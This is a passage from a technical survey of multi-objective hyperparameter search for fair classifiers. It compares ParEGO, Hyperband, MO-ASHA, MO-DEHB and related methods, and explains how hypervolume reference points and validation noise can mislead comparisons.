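| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
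| F | 0.24 | 0 | | | infinite |

If the next population has room for four, NSGA-II drops B. Many users would consider B the best compromise, but crowding distance measures only spacing. NSGA-II always keeps F, which is no better than a constant classifier, because F is at the end of the front.

*FairRF* uses a small search that trains roughly 200 forests in about ten minutes. There are 13,230 possible configurations, each consisting of five random forest hyperparameters and the share of protected attribute values to flip in the training data, for example from male to female. The search starts with 50 configurations and evaluates about six new ones in each of 25 generations. Flipping makes the recorded sex less informative up to a share of 50%. Above that, it becomes informative again but in reverse, and a share of 100% swaps men and women.

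### ParEGO: new weights for every trial

Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement needs a single score. ParEGO creates one by drawing new weights for each trial:

1. Draw random weights w_1, …, w_m that add up to 1.
2. Use them to calculate a score for every configuration in the archive.
3. Fit a surrogate model to these scores and choose the candidate with the largest expected improvement.
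4. Train the candidate, store all its objective values and return to step 1.

The score, which the search minimises, is

s(x) = max_i w_i f_i(x) + ρ Σ w_i f_i(x)

This is the Chebyshev form plus the weighted sum multiplied by a small constant ρ, such as 0.05, to break ties. Of the seven models, A scores best with weights of 0.8 on error and 0.2 on DSP, B with 0.4 and 0.6, and D with 0.1 and 0.9. Changing the weights over many trials therefore directs the search to different parts of the front.

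Unlike Fairband's changing weight, ParEGO's new weights work with Bayesian optimisation, because ParEGO stores the objective values separately and recalculates every old score with the new weights, without retraining. A simpler version, which Schmucker and colleagues call Random Weights, uses an ordinary weighted sum in step 2.

### Expected hypervolume improvement

Another Bayesian approach keeps the objectives separate and fits a surrogate to each. It then chooses the candidate that should add most to the hypervolume (HV), the volume of objective space that the front dominates:

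EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)]

Here P is the current front and f(x) is the candidate's uncertain vector of objectives. Suppose the front consists of A, B, C, D and F, and the surrogates predict an error of 0.17 and a DSP of 0.05 for a candidate. If the prediction is exact, the candidate adds a rectangle of 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 in the wide space between C and D. A candidate with an error of 0.145 and a DSP of 0.17 would add only 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 between A and B. The rule therefore favours large gaps in the front and needs no weights. When predictions are uncertain, it averages the added volume over the possible outcomes, so a candidate with an uncertain result can still be worth trying.

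Related methods select trials differently. SmsEGO calculates the added volume from optimistic predictions, while PESMO chooses the trial that should most reduce uncertainty about the location of the front.

### Successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA

The methods so far can fully train every configuration, including the bad ones. Successive halving, which runs inside each of the Hyperband tournaments described earlier, trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction 1/η, trains those η times as long, and repeats. With the usual η = 3, it keeps a third of the configurations each time.

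Early elimination can discard configurations that learn slowly but end up performing well. Hyperband's later tournaments reduce this risk by giving each configuration more training at the start. If R is the maximum amount of training, a tournament with s rounds of elimination starts each configuration with Rη^(−s). For R = 81 and η = 3, the five tournaments start with 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units. The last has no elimination, so it can't discard slow learners early.

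Hyperband chooses the best third of configurations only after every configuration in a round has finished, so on several machines the fast workers sit idle while the slowest model trains. ASHA, the asynchronous form, removes the wait. When a worker becomes free, ASHA searches from the highest training level down for a configuration that is in the top third at its level and has not yet been promoted. If there is one, the worker trains it further. Otherwise, the worker starts a new random configuration at the lowest level. However, ASHA decides on incomplete information, so if the first three configurations to finish are all poor, it still promotes the best of them.

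### What counts as promising

With one objective, the top third is the third of configurations with the lowest error. In 2020, Schmucker and colleagues extended this to several objectives by drawing 100 random weight vectors separately for each configuration. They scalarised the configuration's objectives with each vector and used the lowest of the 100 results as its score. They tried both the weighted sum and ParEGO's formula for the scalarisation.

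Taking the lowest result over 100 random weight vectors gives a weighted-sum score close to the model's smallest objective value, because one of the vectors will put almost all the weight on that objective. For the seven models, the scores are roughly 0.002 for F, 0.02 for D, 0.09 for C, 0.10 for B, 0.11 for E, 0.12 for G and 0.14 for A. The useless model F ranks first, and A, the most accurate, ranks last, behind two models that are not on the front. ParEGO's formula also puts F first and A last. Since fairness gaps are often smaller numbers than errors, taking the lowest result tends to favour models with small gaps, however inaccurate they are.

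The following year, Schmucker and colleagues noted that linear scalarisation concentrates on the objective with the smallest magnitude, and proposed selecting by the geometry of the front instead. Their method, MO-ASHA, sorts the configurations at each training level into fronts, as NSGA-II does. It ranks configurations within a front by either crowding distance or EpsNet, which starts with one configuration and repeatedly adds the one whose nearest chosen configuration is farthest away.

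If EpsNet starts with A and both objectives are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it ranks the models A, F, C, D, B. Crowding distance ranks them A, F, D, C, B. If only three models could continue, EpsNet would therefore keep C where crowding distance would keep D. The published pseudocode for EpsNet swaps the minimum and maximum, so implementers should follow the description in the paper's text.

Geometry does not solve the problem of useless models. Both rules promote F alongside A, but they do at least keep A.

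### Hyperband with random weights on Adult and COMPAS

Schmucker and colleagues first tested existing Bayesian methods on error and DSP. They tuned XGBoost on Adult and COMPAS for 80 trials with five random seeds, and compared ParEGO, smsEGO, PESMO and a method from the Dragonfly library with random search and Random Weights. All the methods found fronts of similar quality, and random search is easy to run in parallel, so they based their Hyperband method on it.

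In the main experiments, they tuned seven hyperparameters of XGBoost and ten of a small neural network, again with five seeds. The network could train for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and XGBoost for up to 256 rounds, each of which adds a tree. By their formula, Hyperband's first tournament starts with 81 networks trained for about 2.5 epochs each, or 243 XGBoost models of about one tree each.

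With error and DSP as objectives, Hyperband with either scalarisation found fronts with a larger hypervolume and more models in less time than the Bayesian methods. The result was the same when DEO was added as a third objective and DFP as a fourth. PESMO is missing from the comparisons with three and four objectives because its software had numerical problems.

Hyperband had an advantage in the comparison because it could use several workers at once. Schmucker and colleagues restricted every method to one worker in a follow-up with neural networks on the Adult dataset. Hyperband still beat the Bayesian methods, so parallel computing does not explain all of its lead.

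They also compared the most accurate model with a DSP of at most 0.1 from each method. FairBO appears here with neural networks and XGBoost instead of the linear model described earlier. The figures are validation errors:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FERM | 0.164 | 0.285 |
| SMOTE | 0.178 | 0.321 |
| FairBO, neural network | 0.167 | 0.316 |
| FairBO, XGBoost | 0.160 | 0.313 |
| Hyperband with random weights, neural network | 0.168 | 0.324 |
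| Hyperband with random weights, XGBoost | 0.159 | 0.310 |

FERM remains clearly ahead on COMPAS. On Adult, XGBoost tuned by Hyperband has an error 0.005 lower than FERM's, but this difference is smaller than FERM's standard deviation of 0.010. The choice of model matters more than the choice between FairBO and Hyperband, whose results with XGBoost differ by at most 0.003. Hyperband's advantage is that its search did not use the limit, so the same front would also serve a user with a different limit.

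### MO-ASHA: geometry against scalarisation

Schmucker and colleagues tested MO-ASHA with five selection rules: crowding distance, EpsNet, the weighted sum, ParEGO's formula and Golovin and Zhang's hypervolume-based scalarisation. On Adult, they ran each search ten times, tuning a neural network for 30 minutes with four workers each time.

With error and DSP as objectives, crowding distance and EpsNet found the best fronts. Golovin and Zhang's formula did slightly better than the weighted sum, and ParEGO's formula did worst. Random search was competitive at the very beginning, because it trains each model fully straight away, and again at the end of the 30 minutes. Results with three and four objectives were similar.

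A better front overall does not necessarily contain a better model for a particular user. The differences almost disappear for a user who only wants an accurate model with a DSP of at most 0.1. Random search reached an average validation error of 0.166, and the five versions of MO-ASHA reached between 0.164 and 0.167.

The researchers attribute the poor results of linear scalarisation to the concave front on Adult, parts of which weighted sums cannot reach. This conflicts with the mostly convex fronts that Cruz and colleagues plotted, possibly because MO-ASHA's evaluation replaced each objective value with its quantile, its rank among all observed values. This leaves the same models on the front but can make a convex curve concave. The preference for the smallest objective, described above, would explain the poor results whatever the front's shape.

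Two separate tasks had prediction time as an objective but no fairness metric. One used a benchmark of 15,625 image-classification neural networks with recorded results, so the true front is known. On the hardest of its three image sets, the scalarised searches concentrated on very fast networks and missed the slower, more accurate ones. EpsNet found the best front, and random search beat both the weighted sum and ParEGO's formula. On the easiest set, all versions of MO-ASHA did about equally well.

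The other task was to tune language models on the Wikitext2 text collection for 12 hours with one worker. The objectives were word error rate, prediction time and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. On perplexity and error, which mostly improved together, EpsNet again ended with the best front. Random search did badly because training was slow and it wasted much of the 12 hours on unsuitable configurations.

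### MO-DEHB: learning from earlier configurations

Hyperband and ASHA spend less time on bad configurations, but they choose new ones at random. *MO-DEHB* (Awad, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of these random choices with differential evolution. To create a configuration, the algorithm takes three promising ones, adds a multiple of the difference between two of them to the third, and mixes the result with an existing configuration. The new configuration replaces the existing one if it belongs to a better front. If both are on the same front, the algorithm uses hypervolume to choose between them. It also uses crowding distance or EpsNet to choose which configurations get more training.

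The fairness benchmark repeats the Adult task with error and DSP, using ten seeds and a limit that works out at 273 evaluations for ten hyperparameters. Awad and colleagues report each method's hypervolume shortfall from the best known value on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the shortfall was about 0.0117 for both versions of MO-DEHB, 0.0121 for random search and 0.0137 for a modern variant of ParEGO, which came last. Random search beat the three evolutionary methods other than MO-DEHB and both Bayesian methods.

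MO-DEHB's lead on Adult is consistent across seeds but tiny, at 0.0004 of the normalised volume. MO-DEHB also did well on most of the other benchmarks, which involve accuracy and either model size or prediction time. One set of those results should be treated with caution, because the figures for a flower-image dataset match those for another benchmark apart from rounding.

### Expert priors

Most of these methods start with no information about which settings work well, although people who train models often have a rough idea. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) introduced PriMO, which lets the user supply a separate prior for each objective. Each prior is a probability distribution describing where the user expects the best settings for that objective to be. For example, a user might expect the lowest error at a learning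 rate near 0.001 and the shortest training time with a small network.

PriMO begins with MO-ASHA, using a budget equivalent to five full training runs. It passes the fully trained configurations, about three on average, to a Bayesian search with random weights. In each later trial, PriMO picks one of the priors at random and multiplies the acquisition function by

π(x)^γ, with γ = exp(−n²/d)

where π is the prior, n is the number of Bayesian trials so far and d is the number of hyperparameters. With four hyperparameters, γ falls from 0.78 after one trial to 0.37 after two and 0.02 after four, at which point the prior has almost no influence. In a quarter of trials, PriMO ignores the prior altogether. Both features help it recover if the expert was wrong.

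Basu and colleagues tested PriMO on eight deep-learning benchmarks with validation error and training cost as objectives. They ran each search with 25 seeds and a budget equivalent to 20 full training runs. With good priors, PriMO ranked first among established methods, and it found a lower error than Bayesian optimisation with random weights on all eight benchmarks. On ImageNet, its lowest error across all seeds was 0.178, compared with 0.218 for Bayesian optimisation. With bad priors, PriMO started poorly but finished close to the best methods that use no priors. It also found the best fronts when tuning OpenCLIP, a model that links images and text, for model size and two kinds of error.

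To build the good priors, the researchers evaluated 100,000 random configurations, took the best one for each objective, shifted it slightly and centred that objective's prior on the result. Few experts know that much in advance, so the results with mixed priors, where PriMO also ranked first, are a better guide to what a user can expect.

The experiments did not include fairness, which would be an awkward objective for this design. The settings with the lowest DSP produce a constant classifier, so an accurate prior for DSP would direct the search to useless models. A user would do better to centre the prior on settings that reduce the gap while keeping the model useful, such as moderately strong regularisation.

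### Dynamic hyperparameter importance

*Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer, 2026) introduces HPI-ParEGO, which speeds up ParEGO by searching fewer hyperparameters at a time. The method relies on the observation that different hyperparameters matter for different trade-offs. For example, the number of layers may matter most when the objective weights favour speed, and the learning rate when they favour accuracy.

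For the first third of the trials, HPI-ParEGO searches the full space. It then uses Shapley values, which divide a joint gain among its contributors, to estimate how much tuning each hyperparameter could improve the current score. It keeps the fewest hyperparameters that together account for at least 80% of the possible gain, and fixes the rest at their values in the best configuration for the current weights. If the learning rate accounts for 55% of the gain, the number of layers for 30% and five others for 15%, it tunes only the first two. It draws new weights every ten trials instead of every trial, so that the search has time to benefit from the smaller space. One trial in ten is random and uses the full space.

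Theodorakopoulos and colleagues report that their method's final fronts were 62% better than ParEGO's on hyperparameter tuning tasks and 71% better on artificial test functions. They chose 20 tuning tasks, each with seven or eight hyperparameters, on which hyperparameter importance varies between trade-offs. This choice favours their method, but the method also beat ParEGO on randomly selected tasks. Expected hypervolume improvement did very well on the artificial functions but stagnated early on the tuning tasks, so success on smooth test functions is weak evidence of success in tuning real models.

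Part of the gain may come from searching close to a good configuration rather than from measuring importance. In tests that changed one part of the method at a time, the biggest effect came from fixing the unimportant hyperparameters at their best known values instead of at default or random ones. Choosing at random which hyperparameters to fix was consistently worse than using Shapley values, but most of the changes tested made no statistically significant difference.

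HPI-ParEGO trains every configuration fully. It is not yet known whether short training runs could reveal which hyperparameters matter. Neither HPI-ParEGO nor PriMO has been tested with a fairness gap as an objective.

### Why random search did so well

Random search matched or beat sophisticated methods in all three of the Adult studies above. One reason is that a good front needs varied models. Suppose the front has five regions, and 5% of all configurations produce a good model in each. Eighty random trials then have about a 92% chance of finding at least one good model in every region. A Bayesian search may find better models in one region, but refining them further adds little hypervolume.

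Adult also suits random search because models train on it quickly. A 30-minute search with four workers can try many configurations, so a smarter way of choosing them has less to add. Noise in DSP also weakens the surrogate models, because they partly fit chance patterns in the validation set. Random search avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from its results.

Measuring success by hypervolume also makes the methods look more alike than they are. Schmucker and colleagues calculated hypervolume up to an error of 1 and a DSP of 1. A constant classifier on Adult, with an error of 0.24 and a DSP of 0, covers 76% of that area by itself. Every method finds a similar classifier, so their scores can differ only over about the remaining 24%.

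Random search loses its advantage when good configurations are rare or training is slow, as with the language models on Wikitext2. If only 0.5% of configurations are good in a region, 80 trials have a 33% chance of finding one. The fairness experiments tuned one type of model at a time, with at most ten hyperparameters, so they do not show how random search would perform in a full AutoML search space with many model types and preparation steps.

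### What early fairness scores can hide

Multi-fidelity search assumes that a configuration's rank after a little training predicts its rank after full training. This is often reasonable for error but riskier for fairness, because a model that has learned almost nothing can look perfectly fair.

Boosted trees on Adult show why. Suppose boosting starts by giving everyone a 24% probability of a high income, the share of high earners in the data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree can raise this to only about 32%, even for a group made up entirely of high earners. Nobody passes the usual threshold of 50%, so the model selects nobody and has a DSP of 0. A configuration with a higher learning rate may already select some people and have a DSP above 0. After one tree, the configuration with the lower learning rate is therefore on the front because of its DSP, although its DSP after 256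 trees could be the larger of the two.

A gap can also appear late in training, after a model has become useful. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) followed the language model Pythia-6.9b as it learned to infer from a sentence whether a worker was male or female. After about 80,000 training steps, the difference in how well its probabilities matched the correct answers for men and women was 0.05. By the end of training it was 0.73. Stopping at 80,000 steps would have lowered accuracy on a general language test by only 1.7%. A search that relied on the early score would have seriously underestimated the final gap, and accuracy would not have revealed it.

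Fairness scores can also fluctuate without any trend. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times on the newer census income data and measured fairness as the average of DEO and DFP. The F1 score was fairly stable, but fairness changed considerably from one epoch to the next, even after 100 epochs. The main cause was the random order of the training data. In runs with the same order but different starting weights, fairness scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.94.

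A search that compares configurations after nine epochs may promote those that happened to have a good ninth epoch. Full training does not remove this kind of luck. Ganesh and colleagues propose using the variation between epochs of a single run to estimate how much fairness would vary between runs. A multi-fidelity search could apply the same idea by averaging each fairness gap over the last few epochs, which requires extra predictions but no extra training.

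Early scores can still be useful if every gap later grows by a similar amount, because the search depends on the order of the configurations. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares a model trained with a fairness penalty with an otherwise similar model trained without one. The model with the penalty had smaller gaps on average across ten tasks very early in training, and kept this advantage to the end. But the penalty was designed to reduce the gaps, and averaging removes much of the noise, so two ordinary configurations on one dataset are likely to differ less clearly.

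An early model can also be worth keeping. Schmucker and colleagues counted the result of every epoch as a separate evaluation, so a partly trained network could be on the front. If the search saves that network, the user can deploy it and expect its low DSP to hold, subject to the usual validation error, but the gap may not stay small with more training. Requiring a minimum level of predictive performance at each stage would stop nearly constant models from displacing useful ones, although it would also eliminate some slow learners that might have turned out well.

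## Measuring how good a front is

Most of the experiments described so far ranked search methods by hypervolume. Hypervolume depends on a reference point that the researcher chooses. It also depends on measured errors and fairness gaps, so a front that looks good on the data used in the search can look much worse on new data.

### Hypervolume

Let S be a set of configurations and r a reference point with a poor value on every objective. The hypervolume of S is the volume of all the points that lie between r and at least one configuration in S:

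HV_r(S) = volume of {u : for some x in S, f_i(x) ≤ u_i ≤ r_i for every objective i}

With two objectives, this is an area. Take a front with objective values (0.2, 0.6), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), and a reference point of (1, 1). One can cut the area into vertical strips, with a new strip starting at each model:

| First objective | Width | Best second objective | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
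| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The hypervolume is 0.56. Without the middle model it would be 0.47, so that model contributes 0.09. Expected hypervolume improvement estimates this kind of contribution for configurations the search has not yet tried.

According to Karl and colleagues, hypervolume is the most popular measure because it doesn't require knowing the true front. It also respects dominance. If every model in front B has a counterpart in front A that is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true, then A has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is far enough away to count every model.

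A front with a larger hypervolume is not necessarily better for every user. A single model at (0.3, 0.3) has a hypervolume of 0.49, more than the 0.47 of the two outer models in the example. Someone who needs a value of at most 0.1 on the second objective is still better off with the front containing the two outer models.

Hypervolume can also take a lot of computation. In *FoMEMO*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided computing it when they trained a model to propose configurations, using hundreds of millions of artificial problems.

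### How the reference point can decide the winner

Suppose one search returns only model P, with an error of 0.14 and a training time of 60 seconds, and another returns only model Q, with an error of 0.20 and a training time of 10 seconds. Neither dominates the other. With an error reference of 1, the hypervolumes are:

| Time reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0.86 × 40 = 34.4 | 0.80 × 90 = 72 |
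| 1,000 s | 0.86 × 940 = 808.4 | 0.80 × 990 = 792 |

Q scores higher with the first reference and P with the second. Each second added to the time reference adds 0.86 to P's score and 0.80 to Q's, so P overtakes Q at about 727 seconds. The larger the time reference is, the less the difference in training time matters.

Converting both the runtimes and the reference from seconds to minutes divides both hypervolumes by 60, so it doesn't change which is larger. But if a researcher converts the runtimes and leaves the reference at 100, the reference becomes 100 minutes, or 6,000 seconds, and P then has the larger hypervolume.

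The error reference matters just as much. Predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult dataset gives an error of 0.24. With 0.24 as the error reference instead of 1, P scores higher, 4.0 to 3.6, even when the time reference is 100 seconds.

Researchers often use the nadir point, which combines the worst values on the front, or a point slightly beyond it as the reference. In the example with three models, the nadir point is (0.7, 0.6). If the reference is exactly at the nadir point, the two outer models contribute nothing, and the whole hypervolume of 0.09 comes from the middle one. A very distant reference gives most of the credit to the ends of the front.

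In a search for fair models, one of those ends is often a constant classifier. The earlier front on error and DSP, for example, consists of A, B, C, D and the useless model F. With a reference point of (1, 1), its hypervolume is 0.853, and F alone would cover most of that. A search that missed B, C and D, the most useful compromises, would lose only 1.3% of the total. With a reference point of (0.24, 0.20), F contributes nothing, and a search that missed the same three models would lose 84%.

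### Rescaling the objectives

Karl and colleagues report that most publications on multi-objective tuning ignore differences in scale between objectives or handle them ad hoc. They recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1, using its best and worst values.

Linear rescaling multiplies the hypervolume of every front by the same factor, so it can change their order only if the reference point also moves. After rescaling by the observed range, a reference of 1 is the worst observed value, which may come from a single outlier. P has the larger hypervolume if the slowest configuration in the experiment took 1,000 seconds, but Q does if it took 100 seconds. The researcher must also use the same range for every method, because separate ranges would give the methods different reference points.

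Taking the logarithm of time can also change the winner. With an error reference of 1, Q then beats P at both time references. But the result can still depend on the reference point. With an error reference of 0.24, Q wins when the time reference is 100 seconds and P wins when it is 1,000.

The quantile scaling that Schmucker and colleagues used for MO-ASHA keeps only ranks, so the training times of the seven models in the earlier example, from 0.1 to 60 seconds, become evenly spaced. One very slow configuration can no longer stretch the scale, and taking logarithms first makes no difference. But a step from 5 to 40 seconds counts the same as a step from 1 to 2. The ranks also depend on which configurations the compared methods tried, so adding another method can change every method's score.

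Fixed references avoid that problem. The handbook of YAHPO Gym, a collection of tuning problems, lists a minimum and maximum for each objective, based on half a million random configurations. Researchers who use these values can compare their results with later studies. For error, a sensible reference would be the error of the best constant classifier, and for a fairness gap, the largest gap that anyone would accept in a deployed model. Reporting results for two or three references would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of reference.

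### Distance to a reference front, and spread

Karl and colleagues list four qualities of a good front: closeness to the true front, coverage of its whole length, even spacing, and the number of models it contains. Hypervolume combines all four in one number. Other indicators compare the front that was found with the true front or a substitute for it.

Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each model on the reference front to the nearest model that the search found. The ε-indicator is the smallest amount by which every found model would have to improve on every objective for the front to match or beat each reference model. Suppose the reference front consists of the three models above and a search finds only the outer two. The middle model is 0.36 away from each of them, so the IGD is 0.36/3 = 0.12, and the ε-indicator is 0.3.

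Distances depend on scale even more directly than hypervolume does, since a difference of 10 seconds would outweigh any difference in error. IGD can also contradict dominance. Suppose the reference front is (0, 1) and (1, 0). A search that finds (0.6, 0.6) has an IGD of 0.72, while one that finds (0.6, 1) and (1, 0.6) has a better IGD of 0.60, even though the first search's model dominates both of the second's.

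In AutoML, the true front is known only for benchmarks that store the result of every possible configuration. Otherwise, researchers pool the results of all the methods they are comparing and use the combined front as the reference. This reference leaves out any region that every method missed.

Spread and the number of models are poor measures of a front's quality on their own, because a constant classifier extends the front to a DSP of 0 and noisy timing adds models that do not belong on it.

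### Comparing search methods

Researchers usually give every method the same time limit and machines, and repeat each search with several random seeds. They calculate the hypervolume as results come in, subtract it from the hypervolume of the best known front, and plot the difference, called the hypervolume gap, against wall-clock time. Schmucker and colleagues presented their fairness searches this way. Such graphs show which method is best after ten minutes as well as at the end. Many use a logarithmic scale for the gap, which can make a tiny lead look large, as with MO-DEHB's advantage of 0.0004 on Adult.

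Random search, the standard baseline, needs no changes to handle several objectives, because it returns the non-dominated configurations it has tried. The experiments in *YAHPO Gym* (2021) also included random search with four times the budget. A new method that beats ordinary random search but not this stronger version saves less than three quarters of the trials.

Repeating a search with new seeds measures how much its result depends on random choices within the search. If every repetition uses the same validation set, the repetitions do not measure how much the result depends on which people are in that set. A method can therefore score consistently well across 30 seeds and still overfit the validation set.

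When an experiment covers many tasks, researchers often rank the methods on each task and average the ranks. This prevents tasks with large hypervolumes from dominating the average, but it treats a lead of 0.0004 the same as a lead of 0.1.

### Benchmark suites and the missing fairness objectives

Training thousands of models for every comparison is slow, so many researchers use benchmark suites. YAHPO Gym trains neural networks on the results of earlier tuning experiments. These networks predict a configuration's accuracy, training time and other results, so researchers don't have to train a model with it. The suite has 14 scenarios, most of which combine one learning algorithm with many datasets.

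The objectives in YAHPO Gym cover predictive performance, training and prediction time, memory and, in five scenarios, interpretability, but none is a fairness gap. The multi-objective problems that *YAHPO Gym* recommends for comparisons also leave out runtime, and the paper discourages using prediction time as an objective.

*carps* (Benjamins, Graf and colleagues, 2025) combines five collections of tasks, including YAHPO Gym, and provides 3,336 tasks and 28 variants of search methods in total. Running everything would take too long, so it also provides small sets of tasks on which the methods' results are spread out much as they are on the full collection. It has separate sets for developing and testing a search method, which makes it harder to tune the method to the benchmark.

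The number of trials depends on the number of hyperparameters d:

trials = 20 + 40√d, rounded up

A task with 14 hyperparameters therefore allows 170 trials. Counting trials makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't reward a method for avoiding slow configurations. It also hides the advantage of methods such as ASHA that keep parallel workers busy. Benjamins and colleagues leave parallel runs to future work.

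Each search was repeated with 20 seeds, and many of the methods showed no statistically significant difference. The best-ranked method also differed between the development and test tasks, so using only one set could have been misleading. On the multi-objective development tasks, a Bayesian method had an average rank of 1.3, differential evolution 2.2 and random search 2.5. On the test tasks, differential evolution had an average rank of 1.7, the Bayesian method 1.8 and random search 2.5.

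The lists of selected multi-objective tasks include no fairness objective either. All ten test tasks have two objectives, and one is an artificial function. A method can therefore do very well in *carps* without being tested on a gap between groups.

Adding fairness to these suites would be difficult, because a stored accuracy is not enough to calculate DSP or DEO. The suites would have to store each configuration's predictions along with people's protected attributes and true outcomes. They would also need realistic noise to show which methods are most prone to overfitting. YAHPO Gym has an experimental option for noise, but by default it always gives a configuration the same score, so a search cannot benefit from a lucky estimate.

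The predictions can also be wrong. According to YAHPO Gym's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the XGBoost scenarios predict very good performance for a large share of configurations, perhaps because of a flaw in the network that makes the predictions. If too many configurations score well, random search will look better than it should.

### Why a fair model often looks unfair

A measured fairness gap is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, so its real DEO is 0. The validation set has 100 positive cases from a minority group and 1,000 from the majority. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

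√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.048

DEO is an absolute value, so errors in either direction make it larger. The measured DEO of this perfectly fair model will average about 0.04 and exceed 0.05 about 30% of the time.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the minority group. Even with unlimited data on the majority, the standard error would be 0.046. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same ratio of groups would take about 2,300 positive cases from the minority and 23,000 from the majority.

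DSP is usually easier to estimate because it uses everyone in each group. If the 100 positive cases are among 500 minority members, the majority has 5,000 members, and the model selects 30% of each group, the standard error of the difference in selection rates is about 0.021.

A search makes the problem worse because it keeps the configurations with the smallest measured gaps. Imagine 50 equally accurate models that all have a true positive rate 0.05 higher in the majority group. With a standard error of 0.048 and independent errors, the smallest measured DEO among the 50 would be about 0.002 on average. The search would put that model on the front as almost perfectly fair, although it is no fairer than the other 49. A real search evaluates every model on the same validation set, so the errors are correlated and the effect is weaker. But it may also try hundreds of configurations, which makes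 the effect stronger.

Cross-validation helps if the researcher combines the folds correctly. Suppose the same 1,100 positive cases are spread over ten folds. Averaging the gaps from the separate folds, as FanG-HPO does, exaggerates them, and the fair model appears to have a DEO of about 0.12. If the search instead pools the predictions from all the folds and calculates DEO once, the average falls back to about 0.04.

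### AutoxgboostMC: eleven models on new data

Pfisterer and colleagues published a clear example of a front that changes on new data. Their system for boosted trees, AutoxgboostMC, uses ParEGO. After a short search, the user can limit ParEGO's weights, for instance to between 0.1 and 0.9, to avoid the ends of the front.

After training a model, the system also scores smaller, faster versions of it with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its trees, each at 11 decision thresholds from 0 to 1. This yields 44 extra candidates from one training run, and the system keeps those on the front. This finds compromises efficiently, but 120 trials can produce more than 5,000 candidates, so there are many more chances for one to score well by luck.

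The task was to predict income, and the objectives were error and the absolute difference between the F1 scores for men and women. The table shows the 11 models on the front after 120 trials, along with a model from a search that optimised only accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows whether another of the 11 dominates each model on test data.

| Model | Validation error | Validation gap | Test error | Test gap | Dominated on test data |
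|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.125 | not reported | 0.165 | 0.038 | |
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.139 | 0.061 | no |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.064 | no |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.002 | 0.130 | 0.080 | no |
| 4 | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.059 | yes |
| 5 | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.067 | yes |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.001 | 0.156 | 0.060 | yes |
| 7 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.096 | yes |
| 8 | 0.137 | 0.000 | 0.147 | 0.059 | no |
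| 9 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.077 | yes |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.000 | 0.284 | 0.116 | yes |
| 11 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.244 | 0.000 | no |

On validation data, no gap exceeds 0.023. On test data, ten of the eleven models have gaps between 0.059 and 0.116, all larger than that of the model tuned only for accuracy. The exception is model 11, which almost certainly predicts a low income for everyone, since its error is close to 0.24. A model that never predicts a high income has an F1 score of 0 for both sexes, and therefore no gap.

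The validation gaps also did not predict which models would be fairest on test data. Models 1 and 2 had the largest gaps on validation data, but their test gaps were smaller than those of models 3, 7, 9 and 10. Model 10 had a higher validation error than models 1 to 9 but was still on the validation front, so its validation gap before rounding must have been smaller than theirs. A user who asked for the fairest model with a validation error of at most 0.16 would have received model 10, which had the largest gap on test data and made more errors there than the constant classifier.

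Sampling error in the gaps probably does not explain everything. Error rose from 0.158 to 0.284 for model 10 and from 0.125 to 0.165 for the model tuned for accuracy, and these are large changes for a measure that uses every row. Pfisterer and colleagues report one search without standard errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, the results give no evidence that the search found useful models fairer than the one tuned for accuracy alone.

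### Scoring a front whose models dominate one another

Six of the eleven models are dominated on test data, so it is unclear how to score the front. The simplest approach is to drop those six and calculate the hypervolume of the other five. Karl and colleagues describe such a procedure, in which the researcher determines the non-dominated set on the test data.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, raise two objections. The score is too optimistic, because the user sees only validation results and might choose a model that the researcher dropped. The procedure also rewards a search for returning as many models as possible, because the researcher then uses the test data to select the good ones.

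They propose calculating two hypervolumes on the test data, both from the models that the search returned:

- The optimistic front contains the returned models that no other returned model dominates.
- The pessimistic front contains the returned models that do not dominate any other returned model.

The difference between the two hypervolumes is the approximation gap. If it is 0, all the returned models are still non-dominated on test data. It can be 0 even if models trade places along the front, so a user who chose a model for its low error might get one with a small fairness gap instead.

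For AutoxgboostMC, the optimistic front consists of models 1, 2, 3, 8 and 11. The pessimistic front consists only of model 10, because every other model dominates it. With a reference point of (1, 1), the optimistic hypervolume is 0.863 and the pessimistic one is 0.633, an approximation gap of 0.23. Without model 10, the gap would be only 0.012. The pessimistic hypervolume is thus very sensitive to a single bad model, but some users would have chosen that model.

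#### Random forests and linear models on German Credit

Feurer and colleagues tested their method on German Credit, with 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They used random search to tune a random forest and a linear model, with precision and recall as objectives. The table gives the hypervolumes after different numbers of trials:

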